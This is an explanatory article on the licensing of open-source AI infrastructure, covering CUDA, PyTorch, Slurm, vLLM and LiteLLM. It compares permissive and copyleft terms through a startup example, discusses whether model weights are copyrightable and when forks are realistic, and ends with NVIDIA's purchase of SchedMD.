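# Open-source AI infrastructure with proprietary add-ons: licences, shared ownership and safety

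## What AI infrastructure code is and what a licence does to it

AI infrastructure is the software that engineers use to train, run, schedule and connect AI models. It produces and later runs a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine the model's behaviour, which are stored separately in a data file. Much infrastructure code is open source, meaning that its owners publish the source code (the text that programmers write) on terms that let anyone use it, change it and pass it on. Many of those owners are companies, which commonly earn money by selling proprietary add-ons, which are closed modules or services that extend the shared code.

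People disagree about the licence terms and the safety of open-source AI infrastructure with proprietary add-ons. Some think anyone who builds on shared code should be free to close their own version, while others think they should share their changes with everyone. On safety, some people think developers should not publish powerful AI code at all. Both disputes depend a lot on what a licence can make people do and which software it covers.

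### From the chip to the product

Large AI models mostly run on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. Software turns mathematical operations into instructions a GPU can carry out. For NVIDIA's chips that software is CUDA, a proprietary toolkit of compilers and maths libraries. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the toolkit's end-user agreement, lets developers install CUDA and build applications with it, but only for systems with NVIDIA GPUs. They may not modify it, except for the sample code, or use it in any way that would bring it under an open-source licence. They also may not decompile its output to move the result to another maker's chips.

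One layer up is the training framework, a library that researchers use to describe a neural network and that works out how to adjust its weights. Version 2.9.1 of PyTorch, a widely used framework, is under the BSD-3-Clause licence, according to its package information. This permissive licence lets anyone reuse the code, including in closed products, if they keep the notices. The layer below is not open, though. The dependencies listed in *torch 2.15.0* (2026), the package page for the October release, include NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit and cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. Developers can also build PyTorch for AMD or Intel GPUs, or for no GPU at all, so it depends on NVIDIA's software more in practice than by necessity. PyTorch also contains other people's code, and its *LICENSES_BUNDLED.txt* lists many components under Apache 2.0, MIT and other compatible licences.

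Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs spread over many machines, and several teams usually want them at the same time. A cluster scheduler divides them among the teams. Slurm is a scheduler that allocates machines to users for a period, starts and monitors their work, and manages the queue of waiting jobs, according to *Slurm Workload Manager* by its maker, SchedMD. It is licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, which requires anyone who passes on a modified version to offer its source on the same terms. The copyright notice in Slurm's source specifies version 2 or later and adds a linking exception, which permits combining Slurm with the OpenSSL cryptography library.

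Inference means running a trained model to get answers. An inference server loads the model's weights, takes in requests from many users and returns the output. One such server, vLLM, began in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. According to its project page, it has more than 2,000 contributors and supports over 200 model architectures. LF AI & Data's *vLLM Home* and IBM's *vllm-0.21.0+cpuppc64le1 metadata and description*, the record for a 2026 build, both list its licence as Apache 2.0, which is permissive. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts vLLM, PyTorch and Ray, which spreads a program's work over many machines, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025).

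A company that uses several models often puts a model gateway between them and its own applications, so that every request goes out in one format. LiteLLM, a gateway from Berri AI, has two licences in one repository. Berri AI's *LICENSE* places everything outside a folder named "enterprise" under the permissive MIT licence, and the folder has its own licence. The folder's contents were still commercial in BerriAI's *litellm-enterprise 0.1.89* (2026), released on 24 November. This business model, with an open base and paid parts around it, is called open core.

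At the top are agent tools, which let an AI model run commands and edit files on a person's behalf. One example is Warp, a terminal for software developers. In *Warp is now open-source*, Lloyd announced that the company was releasing the client, the part that runs on the developer's machine, under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). The AGPL adds to the GPL a requirement that anyone who lets remote users interact with a modified version over a network must offer them its source code. According to Warp's README, two interface components are under the MIT licence instead. Oz, the cloud platform Warp uses to manage its agents, is a service separate from the client.

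A firm that offers a chatbot or coding agent may well use something from all six layers, and it has to comply with each licence separately. The question "is it open source?" therefore rarely has one answer for a whole product.

### What a licence does

Code is under copyright from the moment someone writes it. The author need not register it or attach a notice, and putting it on a public website does not give the right away. Without a licence, other people can read the code but have no general right to copy it, change it or pass it on. A licence is the owner's permission to do some of those things, usually with conditions. The MIT text in Berri AI's file is a simple example. It grants permission, "free of charge, to any person", to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. Its one condition is that copies must carry the copyright notice and the permission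 text. Someone who drops the notice no longer has permission, so their copying infringes copyright. This is why a licence can be enforced against people who never signed anything.

Licences differ mostly in which acts set off their conditions, so the words for those acts need some care.

*Use* means running the program. *Modification* means changing its source code. *Distribution* means giving a copy, in source or compiled form, to somebody outside the organisation. A person who types a question into a website receives an answer but no copy of the software behind it, so under most licences running a website counts only as use. A *derivative work*, in copyright law, is a work based on an earlier one, and making it requires the earlier owner's permission. An edited version of vLLM is a derivative work, but a separate program that only sends requests to vLLM over a network generally is not.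 Modules that load into the same running program are harder to classify, and lawyers disagree about them. Owners who want to settle the matter in advance write a linking exception, as Slurm's did for OpenSSL. Copyright covers the code as written, not the method behind it, so an engineer who learns how a program works and then writes a new one from scratch has not copied anything that copyright protects.

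An owner can change the licence, but usually only for future versions. If a company publishes version 1 under Apache 2.0 and version 2 under closed terms, everyone who has version 1 can keep using it on the old terms. They can also start a fork, a separately maintained copy, and develop it without the company. However, a user who breaks the licence's conditions can lose the permission. Apache 2.0 expressly makes its grant irrevocable, while the MIT licence does not mention withdrawal, and lawyers have argued over whether an owner could in theory withdraw a free permission of that kind. In practice, users of permissively licensed code treat the permission as permanent. When vLLM joined a foundation in 2024, its developers promised that its licence and trademark would be "irrevocably open". This goes further than the licence because it also covers future versions.

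Proprietary terms, by contrast, can let a vendor end users' right to use its software. NVIDIA may end the CUDA agreement if it decides, at its sole discretion, that continued use of the toolkit is no longer commercially viable. Users must then stop using it and destroy their copies, but applications they have already distributed under the agreement are unaffected.

Changing a licence also requires the consent of the copyright holders. A shared project can have many, because by default each contributor (or their employer) owns the part they wrote. Some companies therefore ask outside contributors to sign a contributor agreement, a contract that gives the project's owner rights over their code, often including the right to relicense it.

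Most licences for AI code belong to one of six families:

| Family | What the recipient must accept | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | Keep the notices; closed products are allowed | PyTorch, vLLM |
| Copyleft | Anyone who passes on a modified version must offer its source under the same licence | Slurm |
| Network copyleft | As copyleft, and remote users of a modified version must get an offer of its source too | Warp's client |
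| Source-available | Anyone may read and use the code, except for some purposes, usually a competing service | Elastic License |
| Use-restricted | No use for the harmful purposes on a list | Meta's licence for its Llama models |
| Proprietary | Only what the owner's agreement permits | CUDA |

The first three families meet the Open Source Definition, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains. The other three do not, even when the full source is public, because they limit who may use the code or for what. A licence can also fit more than one row. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, combines a list of prohibited uses with a limit on commercial use above a certain number of users and a ban on using Llama to train competing models.

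### Why model weights fit these notions badly

All of this assumes that somebody wrote the text. A training run produces model weights, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers them. Michael Dolan, who heads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file is "basically data at that point", with no copyrightable work in it.

If Dolan is right, some licence families are weakened more than others. A permissive licence on an uncopyrightable file does little harm, because the recipient can already do what the licence allows. Copyleft and use-restricted licences depend on people needing the permission. If they don't need it, the owner has to rely on contract law, which binds the people who accepted the terms but may not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

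Other licensing concepts are also hard to apply to model weights. Copyleft requires people to share source, but it is unclear what the source of a weights file is. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are strong arguments for treating training data as the analogue of source code. But developers adapt models by training the existing weights further, without going back to the original data, so the weights themselves are another candidate for the source. It is equally unclear what counts as a derivative work. A developer who trains a new model on an old model's answers may end up with a file that shares no numbers with the old one. Copyright would be difficult to apply to that case, and Meta explicitly bans the practice.

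The Linux Foundation's remedy is OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence released in May 2026 that covers everything in a model package. It grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so that the recipient has permission whichever right applies. Dolan is defending his own organisation's licence. Fontana thinks that permissive software licences can be applied to models fairly straightforwardly, and he sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0. He also expects some developers to object to a provision that takes away people's rights if they sue over copyright infringement by the model materials. Some of those developers believe that AI companies misappropriated their open-source code as training data.

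Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed. None of the 40 qualified as open-source AI. He classed half as open weights and half as "weights available", a label for models whose terms may restrict their use.

### A startup and an inference server

Code is the easier case, and one example is enough to compare the licences. A startup takes an inference server that someone else has published, rewrites the scheduler and runs the result on rented GPUs. It sells access through an API, which lets customers' programs send text and get text back.

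The scheduler is a sensible part to rewrite, because a poor one leaves expensive chips idle. In a server like the one vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes, one process receives a customer's request, breaks the text into tokens (the word fragments that a model works on) and passes it to a second process, the engine core. There, vLLM's developers explain, the request joins a queue ordered by arrival or priority. The scheduler chooses which requests the GPUs will process in each step, and one worker process per GPU runs the model. In 2024 vLLM's developers described their scheduler, which worked in lockstep with the GPUs, as a key bottleneck on fast chips. A startup that solved that problem could serve more customers on the same hardware, and it would have an obvious motive to keep the solution to itself.

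Companies build businesses on modified copies of this kind. Neural Magic, which helped to maintain vLLM, published its own fork in 2024. According to its *NOTICE*, parts of the source were under Apache 2.0 or a compatible licence and other parts were under Neural Magic's own community licence.

In copyright terms, the startup has copied and modified the server. Because the scheduler sits inside the engine, the new version is a derivative work, not a separate program. The startup uses that version every day but has not distributed it, since customers receive only text. If it also wrote a billing system that talks to the server over the network, that system would be much more likely to count as an independent work.

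The licence determines whether the startup may keep the new scheduler, the billing system, or both secret. It also determines whether the startup owes the original authors a notice or a fee, owes its customers the source code, or owes nobody anything. These terms may change if the startup gives a bank a copy to run on its own machines, because it would then be distributing the software for the first time.

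## Permissive licences: anyone may build, including closed products

Under a permissive licence, the startup that rewrote its scheduler can keep both the scheduler and the billing system secret, and it owes the original authors no fee. Many companies that write AI infrastructure accept this because they want as many people as possible to run their code. They expect wide use to be worth more to them than control over who profits from it.

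### Why companies give code away

*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) collects several blunt statements by Meta's executives about why the company shares its AI work. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that the widespread use of PyTorch, which Meta created, had "been very valuable for us", because it made outside research easier for Meta to use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote about its Llama models that "Openness isn't altruism". Meta can gain from PyTorch without selling it, because when a researcher elsewhere publishes a better method in PyTorch, Meta's engineers can use it without translating it first.

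Companies also want to share the cost of software that they all need but can't charge much for. In 2025, Red Hat, IBM, Google Cloud, CoreWeave and NVIDIA founded llm-d, an open-source project that spreads inference over many machines. Google and CoreWeave are rivals in renting out GPUs. In the announcement of version 1.0 by llm-d (2026), CoreWeave's Shadi Saba lists problems that every team running inference at scale runs into, such as upgrades that can't interrupt traffic. Saba argues that a common base lets companies "solve them once instead of separately". CoreWeave's customers can still choose between llm-d and an NVIDIA alternative, and Google is building llm-d into a cloud service it sells.

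Companies don't always share the cost of developing open-source software evenly. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examined PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers up to September 2022, when Meta gave PyTorch to a foundation. In each project, the host company wrote about 80% of the commits (saved changes to the code) and outside companies wrote about 20%.

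Other companies earn money by maintaining free code for customers. Brian Stevens, Red Hat's chief technology officer for AI, describes combining vLLM with llm-d and other community projects into a "hardened, supported, and scalable platform". Customers could assemble the same pieces themselves, but many would rather pay a company to test and support them.

In July 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, moved its inference server, Text Generation Inference (TGI), from Apache 2.0 to a more restrictive licence. Dehaene told users in *Text-Generation-Inference v1.0+ new license* that anyone selling a hosted service built on the new versions would need a separate agreement. In April 2024 Hugging Face's Julien Chaumond (julien-c, 2024) announced that TGI was back under Apache 2.0. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2024), Chaumond said Hugging Face had wanted to stop bigger companies from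 hosting "an exact copy of our cloud services", but the new licence brought in no extra business by itself, and the legal uncertainty put off contributors.

Chaumond had little reason to make the company's decision look bad, so the account is fairly credible, but it is only one case. vLLM appeared in the same year under Apache 2.0, which gave hosting companies a free substitute. A restrictive licence might do better on software that has no free substitute.

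### What Apache 2.0 grants and requires

Hugging Face went back to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004). Five of its nine sections contain most of what matters to a company building on the code.

Under Section 2, each contributor gives every recipient a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free copyright licence to copy the work, make derivative works, display and perform it, sublicense it and distribute it. *Licence Profile*, a legal commentary, notes that this list follows the exclusive rights in US copyright law, and describes the grant as far less ambiguous than the BSD wording, which simply permits "redistribution and use".

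Under section 3, each contributor also licenses its patents, but only the claims that its own contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the project it was submitted to. A patent protects a method, so an engineer can infringe one without copying any code. Without this clause, a company could contribute a fast routine to a free inference server, wait for everyone to depend on it, and then demand payment for the patented method inside. Companies that never contributed can still sue over their own patents.

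Anyone who files a lawsuit alleging that the software infringes a patent loses, from that day, the patent licences they had received for it. They keep the copyright licence, so they may keep copying the code, but the other contributors can assert their own patents against them. Under the licence, a company and the businesses it controls count as one party, so a company can't avoid losing its patent licences by suing through a subsidiary.

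Under Section 4, anyone who distributes copies must include the licence, mark the files they changed, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices in any source code they ship, and reproduce the credits if the project has a NOTICE file. The section also makes closed products possible by letting distributors put "additional or different license terms" on their modifications, or on the modified work as a whole, provided they meet the other conditions.

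Section 5 of Apache 2.0 licenses code submitted to the project under the same terms, unless the contributor states otherwise or has signed a separate agreement. The project's owner therefore gets the same rights as everyone else. These rights allow the owner or any competitor to release a closed version later without asking contributors.

Section 6 does not grant rights to the project's trademarks, except as needed to describe where the software came from. A company may tell customers that its server is based on vLLM, but it needs permission to sell the product as "vLLM Pro". Sections 7 and 8 disclaim warranties and liability. Section 9 lets a distributor charge for support, warranty or indemnity, which allows businesses like Red Hat's. The distributor must do this on its own responsibility and protect the other contributors from any resulting claims.

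### What MIT leaves out

The MIT licence sets out its permissions and disclaimer in a few short paragraphs. It doesn't mention patents. Some lawyers argue that permission to "use" and "sell" software implies permission under the licensor's patents, but relying on that argument in court would be risky. The licence has no penalty for a recipient who sues over patents, and it doesn't require distributors to mark the files they changed. It also has no rule about incoming contributions and no trademark clause, although trademark law still protects the project's name.

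Closed products usually meet MIT's notice condition with a list of credits. Verizon, the American phone company, publishes one for its Gizmo Android app that reproduces the MIT permission notice for Lombok, a small programming tool.

The missing patent clause probably matters little for a model gateway like LiteLLM. It matters more for an inference server, because its contributors include chip makers and cloud companies with large patent portfolios.

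### The startup under Apache 2.0

Suppose the startup's inference server is vLLM. Selling API access is not distribution, so the conditions in section 4 of vLLM's Apache 2.0 licence don't apply. The startup can keep the scheduler secret, and it owes its customers no source code or notice and vLLM's contributors no money. The billing system is safer still, because the licence doesn't count programs as derivative works if they remain separable from the server or merely link to its interfaces.

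When the startup delivers the software to the bank, the licence requires it only to include the licence text and notices and to mark the files it changed. It can still deliver the scheduler in compiled form and forbid the bank to pass it on. The bank could get the original vLLM for free, so in effect it pays for the scheduler and for support when the server goes down.

If the startup patents its scheduling method and keeps the code to itself, vLLM's users get no licence under the patent. They get one if the startup later submits the scheduler to the project and the maintainers accept it.

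### Inferact, a company built on code that stays open

Some of vLLM's maintainers now have a business built on it. In *Inferact Launched* (January 2026), Mo, Kwon and colleagues announced Inferact, a company with $150 million in funding at a valuation of $800 million. They promised that vLLM would stay open and that Inferact's optimisations would "flow back to the community".

Inferact plans to make money by sparing customers the work of running the code. Its founders wrote that serving an advanced model at scale takes a dedicated infrastructure team, but should be as simple as starting a serverless database, which customers use without managing any machines. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) took this as a hint of a paid, hosted vLLM, and also found a job advertisement that mentioned monitoring, troubleshooting and disaster recovery.

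Inferact's investors describe its plans a bit differently. In *Investing in Inferact*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led the funding round, Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026) say that the company's main goal for the foreseeable future is to support vLLM with money and developers. Its second goal is a "next generation commercial inference engine", which sounds like more than hosting. Apache 2.0 would let Inferact, like anyone else, keep that engine closed. Inferact promised in a blog post to share its optimisations, but no licence enforces this. Keeping the promise could also hurt its business, because the investors say that nearly all the leading inference services run on vLLM, so every improvement Inferact publishes also reaches potential competitors. The investors expect Inferact to cooperate with those companies rather than compete with them.

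Inferact doesn't own vLLM. The PyTorch Foundation hosts it under what the foundation describes as neutral governance, and vLLM's *Governance Process* states that "No one buys their way into governance" and that the right to approve changes belongs to individuals, not companies. However, five lead maintainers decide when the wider group of project leads can't agree, and three of them (Woosuk Kwon, Simon Mo and Kaichao You) are founders of Inferact.

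### Does openness entrench large companies?

Osborne reports an argument from David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, and from Nick Srnicek, that giving code away mostly helps companies that are already powerful. Large technology companies, they say, present open source as an alternative to concentrated power while using it to set industry standards, collect improvements from users and shape the tools researchers use. Osborne also cites the advice in a leaked Google memo that the company should "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us".

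This can happen without anyone breaking a licence. A company publishes a good framework for free, and researchers learn it. Startups then hire those researchers and build their products with it, and chip makers tune their hardware for it. Anyone offering a rival framework now has to win over all these groups at once, while the first company still decides what goes into its own. Zuckerberg's remark about PyTorch describes much the same process from the side that benefits. The two sides mostly agree about what happens but disagree about whether it harms contributors.

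Outside companies write only a fifth of the commits, so free labour on the framework itself can't be the main benefit of opening it. That counts against one part of the criticism. But commits don't measure the research and products that outsiders build on top of the framework, and Zuckerberg was talking about that research.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry that contributors who think they are building shared infrastructure may be "fueling a pipeline that concentrates power", because the evaluations and tuning techniques they publish also help laboratories that train closed models. Coding agents are one of their examples. A subscription to a leading agent costs much less than paying for the same model through its API, but it usually ties developers to the company's own agent software. That software lets the company record their corrections, debugging and acceptance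 criteria, even when they are working on an open-source project.

It is a good point, but no code licence, including copyleft, would solve the problem. The company learns from watching developers work, not from copying their code. Tan and colleagues propose publicly funded computing and hosting instead. They also think that combining open software with commercial hosting is fragile, because a provider can withdraw the service or change its terms. Apache-licensed code reduces this risk, because a provider that shuts down its servers can't take back the version it published.

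### When a fork is realistic

Supporters of permissive licences reply that anyone who dislikes how a company runs a project may fork it. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the mere threat of a fork encourages dominant contributors to keep the others content. vLLM's maintainers write that they design the code "for easy forking". By June 2026 vLLM had 17,884 forks on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but GitHub counts every copy made to propose a small fix, so few of these are rival projects.

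Keeping up with vLLM's development is expensive, even though anyone can copy the code for free. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that the project merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, about 64 a day. Its automated tests ran for 13 million minutes that month, equivalent to roughly 300 test runners working around the clock. The tests covered 58 pools of machines with different hardware. Partner organisations donate much of this equipment, worth millions of dollars a year.

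A fork's maintainers would also miss bugs that appear only on hardware they don't have. In May, the vLLM team shipped a version with two serious faults and had to release emergency fixes within days. One fault broke an OpenAI model on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips when the model was split across several GPUs, and the other badly slowed a DeepSeek model on NVIDIA's GB200 systems. vLLM's ordinary tests had missed both. The project has since added nightly runs of complete models on four types of accelerator.

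A narrow fork avoids most of this. The startup runs a few models on one kind of chip, so it needs to test only those, and it can take improvements from vLLM when it has time. After TGI changed its licence, LTI, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, kept a fork of the last Apache version for its own research and decided not to sync it with Hugging Face's version. The hosting company DeepInfra promised to keep its Apache-licensed fork up to date and accept outside contributions (Borisov, 2023, *Fork of Text Generation Inference*). It already had a reason to pay for the hardware because its business was running models.

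Some companies don't need a fork. The chip maker Tenstorrent supports its hardware through a plugin, according to vLLM's blog, so it doesn't have to change the main codebase.

A full replacement for vLLM, with support for every chip and for new models as they come out, would need a coalition. Its most likely members are the companies whose engineers Luu thanks for helping with the tests, including AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon and Red Hat. If Inferact or anyone else managed vLLM badly, those companies could probably leave together and take much of the testing equipment with them. Volunteers could not do this, so the right to fork protects large companies from each other better than it protects individual contributors.

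AI agents may narrow that gap a little. Every night, a bot at vLLM looks for newly failing tests and the change that caused them, and it gets both right about 70% of the time. This saves the maintainers work, but a fork would still need the machines to run the tests.

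## Copyleft licences: those who build on the code must share theirs

Supporters of copyleft think the right to fork doesn't protect a project well enough, because a fork contains only the code that others have published. If the startup's secret scheduler makes its server much faster than the public one, customers will go to the startup. The people who wrote most of the server then have to compete with a better version of their own work, and they can't read the code that makes it better. The Free Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the GPL, tells authors in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses* that the licence lets them "avoid the risk of having to compete with a proprietary modified version" of their program.

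The foundation cares even more about users. It thinks everyone who runs a program should be free to study, change and share it, and it refuses companies that want to put GNU code in a closed product, even when the product would bring the code many new users. It makes some exceptions. It recommends Apache 2.0 for programs shorter than about 300 lines, and for some libraries it uses the Lesser GPL, which lets closed programs link to a library if changes to the library itself stay open. The foundation calls the Lesser GPL a retreat that may be worth making if wider use brings more improvements, but admits that it can only speculate about how often that happens. The companies that fund PyTorch and llm-d expect it to happen often.

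Slurm at least shows that copyleft software can spread widely. According to NVIDIA, it runs on more than half of the world's ten fastest supercomputers and more than half of the top hundred. But supercomputing centres mostly run software and rarely sell it, and the GPL places very few obligations on people who only run a program.

### What triggers the GPL and the AGPL

The GPL's duties begin when somebody *conveys* a copy, version 3's term for roughly the same thing as distribution. Whoever conveys a modified program in compiled form must also provide the complete source code under the GPL. A list of changes isn't enough, because the recipient may later be unable to find the original code they apply to. The seller may charge any price but can't make the buyer sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company that includes the source with the ten copies it sells doesn't have to put it online, though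 any of the ten buyers may.

The GPL's sharing requirement does not apply to private use. A company may modify a GPL program, install it on all its own machines and forbid its staff to pass it on, because the Free Software Foundation regards the company as making copies for itself. Giving a contractor a copy to use elsewhere counts as distribution. Version 3 relaxes the rules for giving copies to outside firms that modify or run the program solely on the company's behalf, which helps companies that run their software on rented computers.

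Running a modified GPL program behind a website also counts as private use, so the operator need not share the source. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) closes this gap for network server software. According to *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3*, section 13 is its only material difference from GPLv3. Anyone who modifies the program must make the new version offer its source, prominently and at no charge, to "all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network". Early drafts of GPLv3 would have let authors add this requirement to programs they released under the GPL. Some companies objected to the cost of checking every GPL program for it, so the foundation put it in a separate licence.

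Section 13 applies only to modified versions, so a company that runs an AGPL server unmodified doesn't have to offer its remote users the source code. The program must also be designed to take requests over a network, so a text editor run through a remote login doesn't qualify. For proxy servers, which pass on other programs' traffic much as a model gateway does, the foundation suggests putting the offer of source code on a landing page. Each user needs to see it only once per version.

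### The startup under both licences

Suppose the inference server that the startup modified had been under GPLv3 instead of Apache 2.0. While the startup sells only API access, it can still keep the scheduler secret. When it delivers a copy to the bank, it must give the bank the source code of the whole server, including the scheduler, and it can't stop the bank from publishing that code. The bank may not want to publish it, since it gains nothing by helping the startup's other customers, but a rival could also buy a copy and get the source.

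Under AGPLv3 the startup must offer the source to every API customer. A competitor could open an account, send one request and ask for the scheduler's source code. The startup could still charge for hosting, support and reliability, but it would lose its head start once the competitor installed the code.

The billing system can stay closed under either licence, provided that it really is a separate program.

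### A training lab owes nobody its changes

A lab that trains models, like the startup before it sold anything to the bank, can rewrite a GPL scheduler, run it on thousands of GPUs for months and publish none of its changes, because no copy leaves the lab. Releasing the finished model doesn't oblige the lab to publish them either. The foundation says copyright in a program generally doesn't cover the program's output, so weights don't come under the GPL just because GPL software helped to produce them.

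The AGPL would add little for a training scheduler, because its remote users are the lab's own engineers, who already have the code. People who later chat with the model use the inference server, which is a separate program.

This seriously weakens the argument that a duty to share keeps private versions from overtaking the common one. The companies with the most money and the strongest motive to build better private versions can avoid the duty by not shipping the software. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training, according to Deccan Herald's April 2026 news report *Nvidia SchedMD Buy*, and any of them is free to keep its changes private. The foundation wouldn't call this a loophole in the GPL, because it counts private modification among the freedoms that the licence protects. Labs do have another reason to contribute, because they must merge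 every private change into each new public release, and that work grows with the number of changes. But the same reason exists under Apache 2.0, so it isn't a benefit of copyleft.

### Where one program ends and another begins

Copyleft applies to a whole program, so a company that sells add-ons needs to know which pieces count as one program. To decide this, the Free Software Foundation looks at how the pieces communicate and what they exchange.

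| How the pieces connect | The Free Software Foundation's view |
| --- | --- |
| They are in the same executable file | One program |
| They are linked, statically or dynamically, and run in shared memory | Almost surely one program |
| The main program loads a plug-in, and the two call each other's functions and share data structures | One program |
| The main program loads a plug-in, starts it once with some options and waits for it to finish | Borderline |
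| They run as separate processes and use pipes, network sockets or command-line arguments | Normally separate, unless they exchange complex internal data |

Putting the pieces in separate containers makes no difference, and neither does inserting a permissively licensed "wrapper" between the open part and the closed one.

The foundation says that judges will ultimately decide where the line is, but they have given little guidance so far. In *Plug-ins and the GPL* (1998), Stallman, the foundation's founder, argued that the law makes no distinction between static linking, which copies a library into the program file, and dynamic linking, which loads it when the program runs. *When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?*, a guide from the German legal institute ifrOSS, reports this view as the opinion of some lawyers and says that no court precedent settles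 the question. It adds that Linux developers have tolerated closed kernel modules without resolving whether the GPL allows them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) also concludes that nobody ever cleanly resolved the questions about linking and process boundaries.

Developers can make their position clearer without waiting for a court. The GNU Project advises its programmers to tie plug-ins so closely to the main program that the two obviously form one program. Its compiler, GCC, requires each plug-in to declare that it is compatible with the GPL. Copyright owners who want to allow closed modules can write a linking exception for those that use one specified interface.

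A vendor might want to sell a closed plug-in that chooses which job Slurm runs next. Slurm loads plug-ins into its own running processes, where they call its functions and read its records of jobs and machines, so by the foundation's test the plug-in and Slurm are one program. The vendor could use the plug-in on its own cluster, but selling it on closed terms would break the licence. In the foundation's view, shipping the plug-in alone for customers to install wouldn't help, and the foundation says the same about closed drivers for Linux. The vendor might reply that its file contains none of Slurm's code, and a court could agree. In practice, Intel published its GPU plug-in for Slurm under the GPL, according to the copyright file for Slurm in Debian, a Linux distribution. A closed scheduler plug-in for vLLM wouldn't have this problem, because vLLM is under Apache 2.0.

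A closed client is much safer. Slurm already consists of several processes, and NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* lists separate ones for scheduling, accounting, running jobs and API access. A commercial dashboard that submits jobs through the API process is a separate program by the foundation's test, so its maker can choose any licence. If the server were under the AGPL and the dashboard's maker had modified the server, the maker might have to offer the server's source to the dashboard's users. The foundation asks whether one could reasonably expect a person to interact with the program remotely. That probably covers a dashboard that passes on users' own requests, but it's less clear for an application that calls the server in the background.

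The newest version of Slurm, 26.11, makes this division easier. It supports plug-ins that connect the scheduler to external services, such as the software that manages a quantum computer, according to the quantum-computer maker IQM (2026). By the foundation's test, a manufacturer could publish a small plug-in under the GPL and keep its device software closed in another process. AI agents also usually reach outside tools through separate servers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* points out that a model distributes nothing when it calls such a server to fetch a document, so copyleft on either one does not affect the other.

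### Weights that ship with the code

Some programs depend on a model they include, as a document scanner might depend on a small text-recognition model. If the scanner is under the GPL and a company distributes a version with a better model, the company clearly must give its customers the program's source code. It is an open question whether the company must also give them the means to retrain the model.

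*An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French consultancy inno3, reached its second draft in June 2026. It compares weights to compiled code, because they determine what the program does but people can't fully modify them without the information used to make them. Copyright holders would attach the note to their existing licence. It states that a model the program needs to work as intended is part of the program. Distributors would then have to supply the weights, the architecture, the training code and settings, and either the training data or a description good enough for a skilled person to assemble an equivalent. A distributor who builds on somebody else's pre-trained model would identify it and document its own steps. The note doesn't apply to a model that is only stored on the same disk, or to one that the program calls through a public API.

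inno3 says the note adds no obligations and only explains what copyleft licences already mean. Its main precedent is a note that the owners of the Linux kernel attached to their licence, which tells developers that ordinary programs using the kernel are not derivative works. The software industry has relied on that note for decades without a court ever testing it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. The Linux note is a concession, and it is easy to hold owners to a promise that they won't enforce something. inno3's note tells other people that they owe more than they may have thought. inno3 accepts that a judge could disagree, and expects the note mainly to make it harder for a distributor to claim that it misunderstood the licence.

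The foundation's own guidance limits how far this could go. According to that guidance, a program written for an interpreter is "just data" to the interpreter, and the GPL can't limit which data people use. An inference server that loads whichever model its operator picks works a lot like an interpreter, so a GPL licence on the server would probably not extend to the weights it runs. The case for the GPL covering the model is stronger for the scanner, because its model is built in.

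What a distributor must share also depends on whether weights count as source code or as compiled code. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that checks combinations of code, data and models for licence conflicts. The paper had to stretch the GPL's terms to apply them to models at all, and it puts weights in the same category as source code. On that reading, a distributor who hands over the weights has already handed over the source, whereas on inno3's reading it still owes the training code and settings. The GPL defines source as the preferred form for making changes, and for a model that could be either the weights or the training data.

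Duan and colleagues say a recipient can close a model published on its own under the GPL without violating any terms, because software licences don't define activities like fine-tuning, and most companies offer models as web services, which the GPL doesn't cover. They scored licences for clarity when applied to models. GPLv3 got 2.5 points out of 4, and AGPLv3 got 3.5 because it also covers remote access. Every licence they had drafted themselves got 4, so the ranking partly reflects their own view of what a licence should do.

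There is still no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Even if it doesn't, the company with the scanner needs permission to copy the scanner's code, and the GPL grants that permission only to those who license the whole program on the same terms. Bundling would therefore subject the distributor to copyleft terms that couldn't be enforced on the weights alone, provided that a court accepts the model as part of the program.

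Nobody has tested the note on a real product yet. inno3 plans to start with Hermine, a licence-compliance tool it helps maintain, but Hermine had no model in it when inno3 described the plan. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes extending copyleft to models trained on copyleft code.

### Slurm under NVIDIA

In December 2025 NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm and sells support for it. NVIDIA promised to keep developing and distributing Slurm as "open-source, vendor-neutral software". Slurm also schedules work on the chips of NVIDIA's competitors, so its users had reason to ask how long it would stay neutral.

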